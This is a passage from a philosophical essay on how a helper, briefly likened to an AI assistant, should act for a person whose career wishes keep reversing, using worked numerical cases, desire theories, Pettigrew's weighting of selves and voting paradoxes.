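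Under the present-phase rule, the helper compares only the gain and loss within the current phase. At the start of a teaching phase Mara is on stage, and moving her to the classroom turns three months at −2 into three months at +2, a gain of 12, with a loss of c from the move. At the start of a performing phase, moving her back turns four months at −3 into four months at +3, a gain of 24, again with a loss of c. The helper therefore moves her in both directions whenever c is under 12. But the move to the classroom leads to a second move three months later, so Mara loses 2c for the gain of 12, while the helper counts only the first c.

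If she starts on stage, the two rules produce these results:

| Switching cost c | Present-phase rule, total per cycle | Sum rule, total per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Follows every swing: 12 | Follows every swing: 12 |
| 8 | Follows every swing: 2 | Stays on stage: 6 |
| 11 | Follows every swing: −4 | Stays on stage: 6 |
| 15 | Stays on stage: 6 | Stays on stage: 6 |

Between 6 and 12, the present-phase helper switches back and forth even though doing so is a net loss under the sum rule. In the even case, where both phases last three months and both wishes have strength 1, this range is 3 to 6.

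A short horizon can also cause too little movement. Suppose c is 30 and Mara is in the classroom when a performing phase begins. Moving her would gain only 24 before the phase ends, which is less than c, so the present-phase helper leaves her there, and does the same at the start of every later performing phase. Over ten cycles she ends up with −60. A helper following the sum rule would move her once, losing 30, and keep her on stage, for a total of 30.

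The threshold of 6 assumes that a move takes effect at once. If each move needs a month's notice, Mara spends the first month of every phase in the life she no longer wants, and following the swings yields 8 − 2c per cycle. It then beats staying on stage only if c is under 1. The delay therefore has the same effect on the comparison as adding 5 to the switching cost. A helper who can predict the swings can restore the threshold of 6 by giving notice a month early.

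The cause of the reversals also matters. If they are choice-driven, Mara keeps wanting to teach as long as the helper keeps her on stage, and she loses 14 for every seven months there. Following the swings is then better at any c under 16. Two helpers could therefore agree on the sum rule and every number in the case, yet choose differently at c = 10 because they disagree about what a refusal would do to her. The present-phase helper has less to find out, mainly how long the current phase will last, which is an advantage when nobody knows why she alternates.

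### Selling the instrument

An irreversible act is worse than flip-flopping, which loses a limited amount in each cycle and which the helper can stop at any time. Suppose that early in a teaching phase a dealer offers to buy Mara's instrument for money worth 10 to her in the units of the case. She wants to sell, but she can't replace the instrument and can't perform without it.

A present-phase helper agrees to the sale, because she gains 10 and will not miss the instrument before the phase ends. After that she teaches throughout, at −6 per cycle. If c is 3, following the swings would have given her 12 per cycle, so the sale leaves her 18 worse off in every later cycle, and the first of these alone outweighs the gain of 10. The same could happen with a brief desire to be rid of the instrument, if it is strong and the dealer acts quickly.

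The sum rule blocks the sale even if the helper sees only a small chance of more swings. Over ten cycles the loss comes to 180, so a 6% chance that Mara goes on alternating is enough to outweigh the 10. The calculation would be different if she had settled down for good. In a teaching phase she may sincerely insist that she has, but she has probably said so before.

Someone drawn to the present-phase rule could add a safeguard that the helper does nothing irreversible until Mara has asked for it in both phases. This would also stop her from letting her teaching licence lapse while on tour. But it lets her wishes in the absent phase block her present ones, which the present-phase rule on its own does not allow. If she could buy a similar instrument later, no such block would be necessary, because the sale would just be a move with a high c. The present-phase helper would still ignore the cost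 of buying the replacement.

### Whether flip-flopping is a fault in itself

The objection to flip-flopping so far has been that a person loses by it. Some philosophers think there is something wrong with a person who keeps reversing even when she loses little, and one argument for this view uses a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person is willing to make, that leaves her with what she began with and less money. In the usual example, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and pays a penny each time. Her own choices make the loss certain, which is supposed to show that her preferences are irrational.

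Mara is open to a money pump because her preferences change, even though they are not cyclic at any one time. The preferences of Doody's fruit trader also change, but unlike the trader, Mara ends up with a net gain if c is less than 6.

For c between 6 and 12, the argument looks stronger because she could have had more by staying on stage, but only the performing phase loses if each move is counted against the phase that asks for it. At c = 8, following the swings gives the performing phase 12 − 8 = 4 and the teaching phase 6 − 8 = −2, while staying on stage would give them 12 and −6. The performing phase therefore loses 8 by the switching, and the teaching phase gains 4 and has no reason to complain. Both phases do worse than they would by staying on stage only if c is above 12, and at that point the present-phase helper stops moving her.

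Someone who accepts Hare's requirement will see a waste of 4 units per cycle. Someone who agrees with Hedden that a person's time-slices relate to each other much as different people do will instead see a transfer between two parties, perhaps an unfair one. The money-pump argument can't be used to establish the first view because it already depends on it, since only on that view has a single person lost by her own standards.

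*Are intentions reasons?* (Broome 2001) argues that intentions are not reasons for action, so a decision doesn't count for something merely because a person has made it. If intentions were reasons, Mara could make it right to leave the classroom just by deciding to, even if she had no good reason beforehand. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Broome thinks that intentions bind people through consistency, so that someone who intends an end must also intend the means, but this doesn't show that the end was worth having. Broome's Abraham, who turned back at the foot of the mountain, had no extra reason to go on just because he had set out. In the same way, Mara's decision in January does not by itself give her a reason to stay on tour in May.

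Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that a person can still lose something by reversing a decision. His example is Sartre's young man, who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French, and who regards the two duties as non-comparable. The young man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. This is sometimes called brute shuffling, because no new reason prompts the change. Each decision accords with a value he holds, so he governs himself at each moment, but by switching he breaks the links that hold a planned activity together over time. Had he stuck to either choice, he would have governed himself both at each moment and over time. Bratman compares a person who carries out her own plan to two people acting together, whose intentions refer to each other and whose detailed plans fit.

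This argument may not fully apply to Mara, who prefers teaching in June, whereas the young man thinks neither option is better even while he is choosing. If she has good reason to change course but stays on stage because of a plan she made in April, Bratman would call it stubbornness, and she would not be governing herself in June. His argument applies to her better if, in both phases, she regards the two lives as non-comparable and her phases only determine which one she happens to pick. She could then stick with either life without acting against her own judgement, and a helper who moved her every few months would be helping her to shuffle.

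Mara could also plan to alternate. If she planned, for example, to tour for four months and teach for three, each move would carry out the plan. Bratman describes someone who keeps to her plan of earning a law degree but changes from criminal law to tort law. The larger plan still connects her earlier and later choices, although on his account she loses a little self-governance if she could have kept to her plan to study criminal law.

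Bratman rejects the suggestion that a person's earlier and later selves strike a bargain, because the earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one breaks it. This objection is good when a person changes once, but weaker for Mara, whose performing self returns in August. If her teaching self has sold the instrument by then, her performing self can retaliate by letting the teaching licence lapse.

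Talk of separate selves can go too far. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and orders it at noon. Philosophers have asked how she can be acting autonomously if her earlier self made the choice, yet following through like this is ordinary. So keeping to an earlier decision need not mean submitting to another self, and Mara might sometimes finish a tour in that spirit. The comparison is limited, though, because the burrito eater still wants her lunch at noon.

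A norm of rationality can connect different times without requiring constancy. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* argues for a norm of filling in the details of one's rough plans. Mara can satisfy this norm in every phase by booking halls on tour and preparing lessons in term, yet still drop each plan when her preferences next change.

Sarah Paul doubts that everyone who makes plans is rationally required to stick to them, although many people often have good practical reasons to do so. The title Philosophie.ch lists for her 2014 paper, *Diachronic Incontinence is a Problem in Moral Philosophy*, presents inconstancy as a moral problem instead. That fits Mara's case fairly well, because a switching cost can include other people's losses as well as her own. Suppose c is 7, of which 5 falls on her and 2 on the pupils who lose their teacher in mid-term. If only her share counts, following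 the swings gives her 8 per cycle, which is better than the 6 from permanent tour. If the pupils' share counts too, it gives 4, and the helper has a reason to refuse her that doesn't depend on whether she is being irrational.

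## Weighing wishes by how long and how strongly they are held

A helper who follows Mara's current wish gives a wish she formed this morning as much weight as one she has held for months. Weighing wishes by duration and strength avoids this, but both are hard to measure when a wish goes away and comes back.

### The trouble with momentary strength

Desire theories of wellbeing hold that only getting what you want makes your life better in itself, and that only failing to get it makes your life worse. The stronger the desire, the larger the benefit or harm. But a desire's strength can change over time, so a desire theory has to specify when to measure it. Under simple concurrentism, it is measured when you get what you want or fail to get it. Hare and the philosopher Chris Heathwood have both defended views of this kind.

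Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023), argues against simple concurrentism from two premises:

- A viable theory of wellbeing must give fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in strength the importance they intuitively have.
- Simple concurrentism does not do this.

It follows that simple concurrentism is not viable. A set of cases supports the second premise. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more than he has ever wanted to finish the book he is writing. Simple concurrentism implies that shouting would benefit him more than finishing. It also implies that if his wish to finish dips just before he writes the last page, finishing benefits him much less than it would have moments earlier.

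A defender could reply that the desires people have during road rage only feel strong. Mariqueo-Russell agrees that a desire's strength can differ from how strongly it is felt, since someone who has forgotten to pay off her credit card still wants to pay it, and most people want to keep their jobs even though they feel nothing about it. But this only makes the awkward cases rarer, because some fleeting desires may really be strong.

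Heathwood has also suggested dividing time into instants, each with its own strength of desire. The objection is that this overvalues activities. If an instant lasts one second, a ninety-minute football match satisfies 5,400 desires, while reaching the summit of Everest satisfies only one. The monthly score in Mara's case adds up strengths in a similar way. This matters little in her case because touring and teaching are both activities, but the score would undervalue a wish to play in one famous hall for one night.

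The first premise relies on intuitions that are clear in the road rage case but less clear in Mara's. Her wish to teach lasts only three months at a stretch, but it has come back many times.

### Average strength and length

Mariqueo-Russell's stability-adjusted desire theory replaces momentary strength with two principles. The averaging principle is that the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on the desire's average strength over its lifetime. The longevity principle is that the benefit is larger the longer the person has the desire. One way to apply the theory is to multiply strength by length, with each further month adding less than the one before, so that faint lifelong desires don't outweigh strong brief ones. The value added by each month might eventually fall to zero.

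The theory includes no formula for these diminishing returns. To illustrate them with a square root, we can count a wish of strength s that lasts m months as s × √m. One performing phase then counts for 3 × √4 = 6. A two-day urge to sell the instrument, with strength 10, counts for about 2.6, so it loses to the performing phase even though it would win on momentary strength.

Bykvist tentatively defended a longevity principle in 2003, as Mariqueo-Russell notes, though without the averaging. Bostrom argues more fully for counting length by adding a second character, Alice, to the case of the wall. Bob wants blue for an hour and then green for an hour, while Alice wants yellow for both hours. If each wish counted once, the three colours would be equally good. But Alice and Bob matter equally, and yellow gives Alice everything she wants, while blue or green gives Bob only half. Treating the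 colours as equal would reward Bob for changing his mind. Bostrom concludes that a wish's weight is proportional to its duration, other things being equal. For Mara, this gives performing 3 × 4 = 12 per cycle and teaching 2 × 3 = 6.

Bykvist also counted only now-for-now preferences. Mariqueo-Russell stays neutral on this restriction, but in Mara's case, weighing by length and strength produces lock-in only without it. Under the restriction, the helper would have only the teaching wish to consider in June, and length and strength would affect only whether satisfying it is worth c. If the restriction is dropped, the performing wish also counts for June and can outweigh the teaching wish.

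A stricter alternative is to ignore unstable wishes altogether. Jason Raibley, whose theory Mariqueo-Russell rejects as too complex, holds that a person's wellbeing consists mainly in realizing what she values, and that she values only what she stably identifies with. If Mara has to identify with a life through both phases, neither of her wishes qualifies, and the helper has no wish to act on. If identifying with it throughout one phase is enough, both wishes qualify and the conflict remains.

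### The average of a wish that comes and goes

To apply the averaging principle, the helper needs the average strength of Mara's wish to perform. The lifetime of that wish presumably runs from the first performing phase to the last, and so includes many months when she wanted to teach. The helper could treat those months in at least three ways.

| Months in the opposite phase | Performing | Teaching | Each wish in the even case |
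|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Count as zero | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Count as opposition | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0 |

For example, the score for performing is (4 × 3)/7 = 1.71 if the three teaching months count as zero, and (4 × 3 − 3 × 2)/7 = 0.86 if they count as opposition.

Performing comes out ahead on every reading, but the choice of reading still matters in the even case. There, the opposition reading gives both wishes an average of zero, so Mara would count as someone who has never cared which life she leads, although she has cared every month. The helper would then have no reason to spend anything on either life.

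Counting the months when a wish is absent as zero causes a different problem if the helper then multiplies the average by the number of months Mara had the wish. The absences have already lowered the average, so multiplying lowers the wish's score for them a second time, which can change the result. Suppose Mara wanted to perform for 3 months with strength 3 and to teach for 4 months with strength 2. Performing has the larger total, 9 to 8. Its average over the 7-month cycle is also larger, 9/7 to 8/7, but multiplying these averages by 3 and 4 months gives 3.86 for performing and 4.57 for teaching, so teaching wins.

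Leaving the other months out avoids both problems. With proportional returns, the average multiplied by the length is then the total, which is 12 for performing and 6 for teaching. But this reading assumes that the wish is absent in the other phase, which may be false. Like the forgotten wish to pay off a credit card, Mara's wish to perform might persist while she teaches, but be weaker than her wish to teach. Suppose that her wish to perform has a strength of 4 in performing phases and 1 in teaching phases, while her wish to teach has a strength of 1 in performing phases and 3 in teaching phases. The original strengths of 3 and 2 are then the differences between the two wishes in each phase. Neither wish has a gap, and their averages over all the months are 2.71 for performing and 1.86 for teaching.

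Bostrom points out that if a dormant wish gained weight over time, someone who wanted to be king could strengthen his claim by sleeping for millennia. Bostrom therefore measures duration in experienced time, so dreamless sleep adds nothing. He is also inclined to think that even a waking person's wishes count only while she is aware of them. If so, a helper would have to find out how often Mara thinks about the stage while she is teaching.

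An average also hides trends. Mariqueo-Russell compares a desire that triples in strength before its satisfaction with one that falls to a third. The two last equally long and have the same average strength, so the theory gives them equal weight, although many people would think that satisfying the rising desire does more good. The reply is that satisfying the rising desire often feels better, and that people also want such feelings. That reply doesn't help someone who is planning ahead on another person's behalf. If Mara's wish to perform had strengths of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in five successive phases, its average would still be 3, well above a steady 2 for teaching, even though she might never have a sixth performing phase.

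### One wish with gaps, or several wishes

With diminishing returns, the helper also has to decide whether a returning wish is the old one or a new one. Two blocks of 3 months count for √6 = 2.45 if they belong to one wish, and for √3 + √3 = 3.46 if they are two wishes. Counting them separately would therefore mean that an interruption adds weight. If Mara had doubts for a day in the middle of a four-month tour, her wish to perform would split into two wishes of about two months each, and their combined weight would be about 8.5 instead of 6.

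The way of counting makes no difference to the comparison between Mara's two careers as long as the pattern is regular. Performing outweighs teaching by a factor of 1.73 either way, after one cycle or ten. But the way of counting matters when one of these wishes competes with a steadier one. Suppose that Mara has also wanted to live near her mother, with strength 3, throughout the 70 months of ten cycles. That wish counts for 3 × √70 = 25. Her wish to perform has the same strength but was present for only 40 of those months. It counts for 19 if it is one wish and 60 if it is ten. If it is counted as ten, she would have to move away from her mother because she keeps changing her mind about her career.

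Merging the phases into one wish looks better, but the helper then has to judge which wishes are the same. Mara may want to tour with a band in January and to play alone in August. Bostrom raises this difficulty with an example in which Bob's favourite colour drifts from blue to green. If every shade counts as a separate wish, Bob has infinitely many wishes, and they outweigh those of a thousand people like Alice.

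Proportional weight gives the same total whether the wish is counted as one or two, since 3 + 3 = 6. Its drawback is that a weak wish can count for too much if it lasts long enough, which diminishing returns were meant to prevent. A wish with a strength of only 0.1 that lasts 50 years counts for 60, five times as much as a performing phase. With square-root returns, it counts for 2.4, less than half as much as a performing phase. A helper has to accept one of these problems, and the proportional version is probably safer for someone like Mara, whose main wishes are all fairly strong.

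### Pettigrew's weights

Instead of weighing wishes, a helper could weigh the selves who have them. Pettigrew, in the book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives each option an overall value that is a weighted average of its value to a person's past, present and future selves:

U(option) = α₁U₁(option) + α₂U₂(option) + … + αₙUₙ(option),

where Uᵢ is the value the option has for self i, and the weights αᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

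Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with Anne, who is choosing between travelling and settling down with a child. Her past and future selves value settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, and for her present self the numbers are reversed. With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, travelling scores higher, at 1.6 to 1.4. If half of the future weight goes to a possible self who values settling down at 5, settling down scores higher, at 1.85.

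We can treat Mara in each month as a separate self. Her selves in performing months value a career on stage at 3, and those in teaching months value it at −2. If all months have equal weight, the stage scores 0.86 and the classroom −0.86, the same as on the opposition reading, so the helper would put her on stage permanently.

Unequal weights can bring back the flip-flopping. Suppose Mara gives a share p of the weight to her present self and spreads the rest evenly over the months of a cycle. In a performing phase, she always chooses the stage. In a teaching phase, she chooses the classroom if p is more than 0.3, because the performing months then have less than 0.4 of the weight, and the two options tie at 0.4 (3 × 0.4 = 2 × 0.6). With Anne's weight of 0.6 for the present, Mara would choose the stage in every performing phase and the classroom in every teaching phase.

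Pettigrew's reasons for unequal weights have a similar effect. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that he lets a self count for more if it is closely connected to the present one, through memories and beliefs or through shared values. In April, Mara shares more values with her August self than with her June self, although June is nearer. So in each phase she would give extra weight to other months of the same phase. A helper without this partiality is more likely to end up with equal weights and lock-in.

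The result can also depend on how much detail the description of the options includes, as Pettigrew shows with the example of adopting a child, Sophie. Each of his selves values being her parent at 2 and not being her parent at 1, so adopting looks better. But Sophie may be an introvert or an extrovert, and he expects his beliefs about her and how much he values each possibility to change together over the years. When he treats the two possibilities as separate outcomes and gives his selves equal weight, adopting scores 0, which is lower than not adopting. He recommends describing the options in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. Mara's helper should therefore ask about pay, pupils, halls and hotels in both phases before comparing "the stage" with "the classroom", because some of these may matter to her in only one phase.

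### Deciding on the record so far

Future selves pose a practical problem, because a helper has to predict what they will want. A helper who distrusts predictions could use only the record so far. The helper would add up how strongly Mara held each wish in the months she held it, and arrange the life with the larger total. Recording the strength each month would also address a worry that Strohmaier and Messerli have about past selves, that people remember poorly how much they valued an experience.

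Suppose that the record begins with a teaching phase.

| End of month | Phase just finished or under way | Teaching total | Performing total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Teaching | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | Performing | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | Performing | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | Teaching | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | Performing | 12 | 24 |
| 17 | Teaching | 18 | 24 |

Performing's total equals teaching's at the end of month 5 and passes it in month 6. The totals are equal again at the end of month 10, but performing leads from then on, and its lead grows by 6 in every cycle. If the helper acts at the end of each month and changes nothing when the totals are equal, Mara switches to performing after month 6 and stays there. With square-root returns and all phases merged, performing takes the lead in month 5 and keeps it.

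In the even case, the first wish never falls behind. It leads by 3 after its first phase, the other wish catches up three months later, and then the first wish leads again. Mara would spend her life on stage if her helper started work in a performing phase and in the classroom if the helper started three months later, even though nothing about her wishes justifies the difference.

The record also makes it hard to recognize a lasting change. After ten cycles that began with performing, the totals are 120 for performing and 60 for teaching. If Mara then settled into wanting to teach for good, it would take 30 months for the totals to become equal. With diminishing returns, each new month adds little to a wish that already has a long history, so using the square root would increase this to 60 months.

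The helper could give older months less weight. Bostrom objects to any principle that favours recent wishes as such, because in special relativity observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events is more recent, so a person could escape an obligation by travelling fast enough. Mara's helper can ignore this objection, but the method also works badly in practice. If every entry loses 10% of its weight each month, performing still leads permanently once the pattern has run for a while. If it loses 20%, teaching leads only in the last month of each teaching phase. The helper then moves Mara to the classroom just as she begins to want the stage, and moves her back a month later. She teaches for one month in every seven, always when she wants to perform, and scores 0 − 2c per cycle, compared with 6 if she had stayed on stage. If the weights fade much faster, the helper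 in effect follows her wish of the moment.

All of this assumes time-driven reversals. If they are choice-driven, there is no lock-in, because a refused wish persists and keeps adding to its total. Suppose Mara starts on stage and after 4 months wants to teach. By then performing has a total of 12, and her wish to teach adds 2 a month, so it takes the lead after 7 months of waiting. She is content in the classroom for 3 months, then has to wait another 3 to return to the stage. She gets each life in turn, but she spends 10 of the first 17 months in the one she doesn't want.

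Mariqueo-Russell considers a similar objection to the longevity principle. If desires gain weight with time, a person who wants to go for a run at some point today should, it seems, wait until evening. The answer depends on what the desire is for. Someone who wants a walk at any time before sunset loses nothing by waiting and may gain. A child who wants to open presents before Christmas is frustrated every day until then, and this harm offsets the gain. Mara's wish in June to be teaching in June is like the child's. A helper who makes her wait can't claim to be adding to the eventual benefit without also counting the harm of waiting.

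### The case for the overridden phase

When lock-in overrides Mara's teaching phases, the helper can say that her wish to teach was weighed and found weaker. Bostrom defends such a decision in the case of Simbad, a sailor who had always wanted a burial at sea but in his last week decided, while fully competent, that he wanted to lie beside his wife in the churchyard. Bostrom mentions several reasons for respecting the later wish, such as that it may be better informed, or may show that Simbad had always wanted a fitting end and had been wrong about what that was. If no such reason applies, and the only aim is to satisfy desires, Bostrom accepts that the sea burial is right.

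Neither of Mara's phases is reliably better informed, so these reasons would not stop her wish to teach from being overridden. But her years can be divided between her wishes, whereas Simbad can have only one burial and the wall only one colour. She has to lose the teaching months only if moving costs too much.

A long record can also seem to count for too little to override a recent change. Pettigrew imagines Brenda, a lifelong atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she asks for a priest. He thinks most people would find her request at least permissible, because her change of values seems genuine. Yet if her wishes were weighed by her record so far, decades of atheism would outweigh her new faith. Mara's wish to teach has a stronger claim than Brenda's faith, because it has returned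 after several periods on tour. Those returns are evidence that it isn't a passing mood, even if they should not add weight in the way that separate counting allows.

Mara may also owe something to her teaching selves. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who gave up time with her friends to practise music and study, then abruptly lost interest in music and won a place to read physics. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours, taught her in the evenings, and wanted her to go to university. Roshni may reasonably take her grandmother's wish into account, and Blandine may likewise give weight to the earlier selves whose work she now benefits from. Mara's performing selves benefit from her teaching selves in the same way if her teaching salary pays for her instrument and her rent between tours.

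Extra weight is a poor way to settle this debt, though. Each teaching month would need twice the weight of a performing month just to make the totals equal. With less, Mara stays on stage and the debt changes nothing for her; with more, she stays in the classroom and her performing phases are overridden instead. If her performing selves owe her teaching selves something, they could settle it better by giving them some months in a classroom.

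## Treating periods of a life as voters

To weigh Mara's wishes, a helper has to compare their strengths across phases. Voting avoids this comparison by dividing her life into periods of equal length, such as months, and giving each period one vote. A month of mild preference counts as much as a month of longing, so the helper only has to know which life she wanted in each month.

### Where the model comes from

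People have long compared the mind to an assembly. Goethe's Faust complained of having two souls in his breast, and Vienneau (2009) quotes Bismarck's reply that he himself had a whole squabbling crowd, where things went on "as in a republic". *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (Steedman and Krause, 1986) applied to one person a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved about societies. Unlike Faust's two souls, which are present together, Mara's wishes alternate, so the helper can get a first-hand account of only one at a time.

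*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) treats a person's possible future selves as voters. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate the expected value of an action, and every leading rule has counterexamples. Briggs reinterprets these rules as voting rules and their counterexamples as voting paradoxes. Briggs argues that all plausible voting rules and all plausible decision rules agree when the voters are unanimous. These voters differ mainly in what they believe, and only one of them will ever exist, whereas Mara's slices differ in what they want and all exist at some time.

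Hedden's work uses the time-slice as a unit but doesn't have time-slices vote. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence, and a conference in Frankfurt whose members hold the same range of views. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't. Hedden explains this by the fact that the physicists have different evidence while Frank has the same evidence all day, and not by the fact that Frank is one person and the physicists are many.

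A vote also treats slices as separate parties. Hedden's paper is about beliefs, but if the view holds for wishes too, rationality does not require Mara in June to accept the result of a vote that included her April slices. A helper who uses a vote needs another reason for it, such as fairness between her phases.

### Majority rule

In the numerical case, performing wins by 4 votes to 3 in every cycle, so majority rule keeps Mara on stage permanently. Weighing by length and strength also favoured the stage, but the two methods agree only because the longer wish is also the stronger one. If she wanted to teach with strength 5, permanent touring would give her 12 − 15 = −3 per cycle and permanent teaching would give her 3, but performing would still win the vote 4 to 3, as it would even at strength 50.

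Ignoring the strength of Mara's wishes does have an advantage when the helper learns what she wants by asking her. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because each month counts as one vote however desperately she wants to teach.

The length of a slice makes little difference as long as it is much shorter than a phase. Weeks, days and Bostrom's one-minute segments all split 4 to 3. If each phase were a single voter, as Pettigrew's long-lasting selves would be, the vote would be tied 1 to 1. A seven-month slice would contain both wishes and would presumably vote for the one she held longer. Every slice would then vote for the stage, and none for teaching.

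The result also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose the ballot also lists alternation, in which Mara spends each phase living as she then wants, and each slice votes for whatever is best for its own phase. If the burden of each move, c, falls on the phase that the move begins, a performing phase gets 12 − c from alternation and 12 from permanent touring. The performing months therefore vote against alternation however small c is. At c = 0.1, permanent touring wins 4 to 3, even though it would give Mara a total of 6 per cycle and alternation would give her 17.8.

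### Who gets a vote

If both phases last three months, each full cycle gives 3 votes to each life, so the count is tied after any whole number of cycles. After 40 years it would be 240 to 240, and two more months would decide the vote in favor of whichever wish she started with.

A helper might try to avoid these ties by counting only recent slices. Suppose the helper counts days, and each day follows the majority from the last four months. When Mara swings to teaching, those four months consist of one month of wanting to teach, from the end of her previous teaching phase, followed by three of wanting to perform. For the first month after the swing, the count stays at 3 to 1 for performing, because each new teaching day pushes an old one out of the window. After that, new teaching days replace performing days, and two months after the swing the count is tied. The next day teaching has a majority,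 and the helper moves her to the classroom. A month later she wants to perform again, but the helper keeps her in the classroom for another two months.

The helper therefore opposes her current wish for two months in every three. Other windows give different results:

| Months counted | When the majority changes | Total per cycle, even case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a month after each swing | 4 − 2c |
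| 2 | 1 month after each swing | 2 − 2c |
| 4 | 2 months after each swing | −2 − 2c |
| 5 | 2.5 months after each swing | −4 − 2c |
| 6 | Never, because the vote is always 3 to 3 | 0 |
| 7 | Half a month after each swing | 4 − 2c |

A longer memory makes the helper slower to respond, until the memory covers a full six-month cycle and the helper stops moving her. With seven months, the helper is quick again, because the earlier six months always cancel out and the latest month decides. People usually consult a longer record to make decisions steadier, so they probably wouldn't expect the seventh month to have this effect.

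Counting by the month instead of the day makes the four-month window even worse. The count is 2 to 2 at the end of the second month, so a helper who changes nothing in a tie waits until the end of the third. By then Mara's wish has changed back, so she spends every month in the life she doesn't want, for a total of −6 − 2c.

The main case has no tie over a full cycle, but counting only recent months can still leave Mara worse off. If the helper recounts the last four months every day, it moves her to the classroom two months into each teaching phase and back to the stage two months into each performing phase. Her total is then −2 − 2c per cycle, compared with 6 if the helper counts all seven months and leaves her on stage.

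If the helper can predict her wishes, future slices can vote too. In the even case, a majority over the next four months moves her two months before each swing, which again puts her in the wrong life for two months out of three. A majority over the last two months and the next two follows her wishes exactly. At the start of a teaching phase, for example, slices from the next two months favour the classroom and slices from the last two favour the stage, so the vote is tied, and the classroom leads from the next day. All of these electorates cover four months of the same life, and the idea of one slice, one vote gives no reason to prefer any of them.

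Future slices are harder to count if Mara's reversals are choice-driven. Suppose a performing phase is about to begin and the helper must choose one life for the next 20 months. If Mara goes on stage, she will want to be there for 4 months and then want to teach for 16. If she goes to the classroom, she will want the stage for all 20. Whichever life the helper picks will lose the vote among the slices that follow. Pettigrew handles uncertainty about future selves by weighting each possible set of selves by its probability. That works when the change doesn't depend on the choice, but here the probability that Mara will want to teach depends on which life the helper chooses.

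### Unanimity

If a change of course needs the support of every slice, no change is possible, because every cycle has three votes against a move to the stage and four against a move to the classroom. If the helper finds Mara in the classroom, a single teaching month can block a move to the stage, even though moving her once would gain her 12 in every later cycle.

A veto makes more sense for acts that can't be undone. It prevents the sale of Mara's instrument, since no performing slice would agree to sell. The safeguard of waiting until she has asked in both phases is a unanimity rule restricted to irreversible acts, and a developer could give an AI assistant a similar objective. But the helper still has to decide what counts as leaving things as they are. For example, if her teaching licence will expire unless she pays a fee, doing nothing changes her options.

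Unanimity can also permit alternation, depending on which phases bear the costs of moving. Suppose Mara pays for both moves out of her teaching salary. Compared with permanent touring, alternation then leaves a performing phase at 12 and changes a teaching phase from −6 to 6 − 2c. The teaching slices gain if c is under 6, which is also the threshold under the sum rule, and the performing slices lose nothing. This requires the performing slices to be indifferent about how Mara spends June. If they want her on stage then as well, they will veto alternation.

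Even a unanimous vote can be misleading when the voters have different reasons. In Pettigrew's example, Isaak and Jeremy both prefer an Italian restaurant, Silvio's, to Thai Garden. Isaak would love the green curry that Thai Garden sometimes serves, but he thinks there is only a 10% chance of it that night. Jeremy thinks the chance is 90%, but he prefers what Silvio's will be serving if Thai Garden has the curry. Silvio's has the higher expected value for both, 2.1 to 1.9 for Isaak and 3.7 to 2.9 for Jeremy. When Pettigrew averages their probabilities and their tastes separately, Thai Garden has the higher expected value, 4 to 2.5.

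Mara's phases could agree in a similarly superficial way. She might want a job with an opera company in both phases, but expect it to involve concerts when she is on tour and school workshops when she is teaching. A helper who records only two votes in favour won't notice that she had a different job in mind each time.

### Three lives and no stable choice

With two options, a vote may tie, or it may override a minority, but it can't go round in a circle. With three options it can. Suppose that Mara also wants to compose at home, and that she has three phases of equal length:

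| Phase | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing | Stage | Classroom | Composing |
| Teaching | Classroom | Composing | Stage |
| Composing | Composing | Stage | Classroom |

Each vote is decided by 2 to 1. The stage beats the classroom with the votes of the performing and composing phases, the classroom beats composing with those of the performing and teaching phases, and composing beats the stage with those of the teaching and composing phases. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers one thing to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. Strohmaier and Messerli find it "at least odd" when a person's preferences are not transitive. Mara's are transitive in every phase, but the majority's form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

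A helper who moves her whenever a majority prefers another life will never stop. The helper moves her from the stage to composing, then to the classroom, then back to the stage, and each round costs 3c. Unlike ordinary flip-flopping, this doesn't require her wishes to change. The same voters produce a majority for every move, so the helper could hold all three votes in one afternoon.

Suppose the helper slows down and makes one such move at each swing, starting with Mara on stage in a performing phase. In the next phase, when she most wants to teach, she is composing, her second choice. In the composing phase she is in the classroom, her last choice. She then returns to the stage for her next performing phase. In each cycle she gets her first, second and last choices once each. She would have got the same by staying on stage throughout, without having to move. A helper who followed her current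 wish would also have made three moves per cycle, but would have given her her first choice in every phase.

The helper could stop after two votes, as in a knockout tournament, but then the order of the votes decides the outcome. If the first vote is between the stage and the classroom, the stage wins and then loses to composing. If it is between the classroom and composing, the classroom wins and then loses to the stage. The life that enters last always wins. *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, notes that fixing a procedure produces an answer without removing the underlying problem. An agent who earns commission on Mara's concerts could also make sure that the stage enters last.

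Some philosophers defend circular preferences. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) describes how they can arise in one person who compares risky options by several attributes, and responds to a series of arguments against them. But even if Mara's circle is not irrational, she still loses c each time a helper acts on one of its steps.

### Arrow's conditions and the Borda count

Arrow showed that the difficulty is not peculiar to pairwise majority voting. As Pettigrew presents the theorem, Arrow required three things of any method that turns the rankings of several voters into one ranking:

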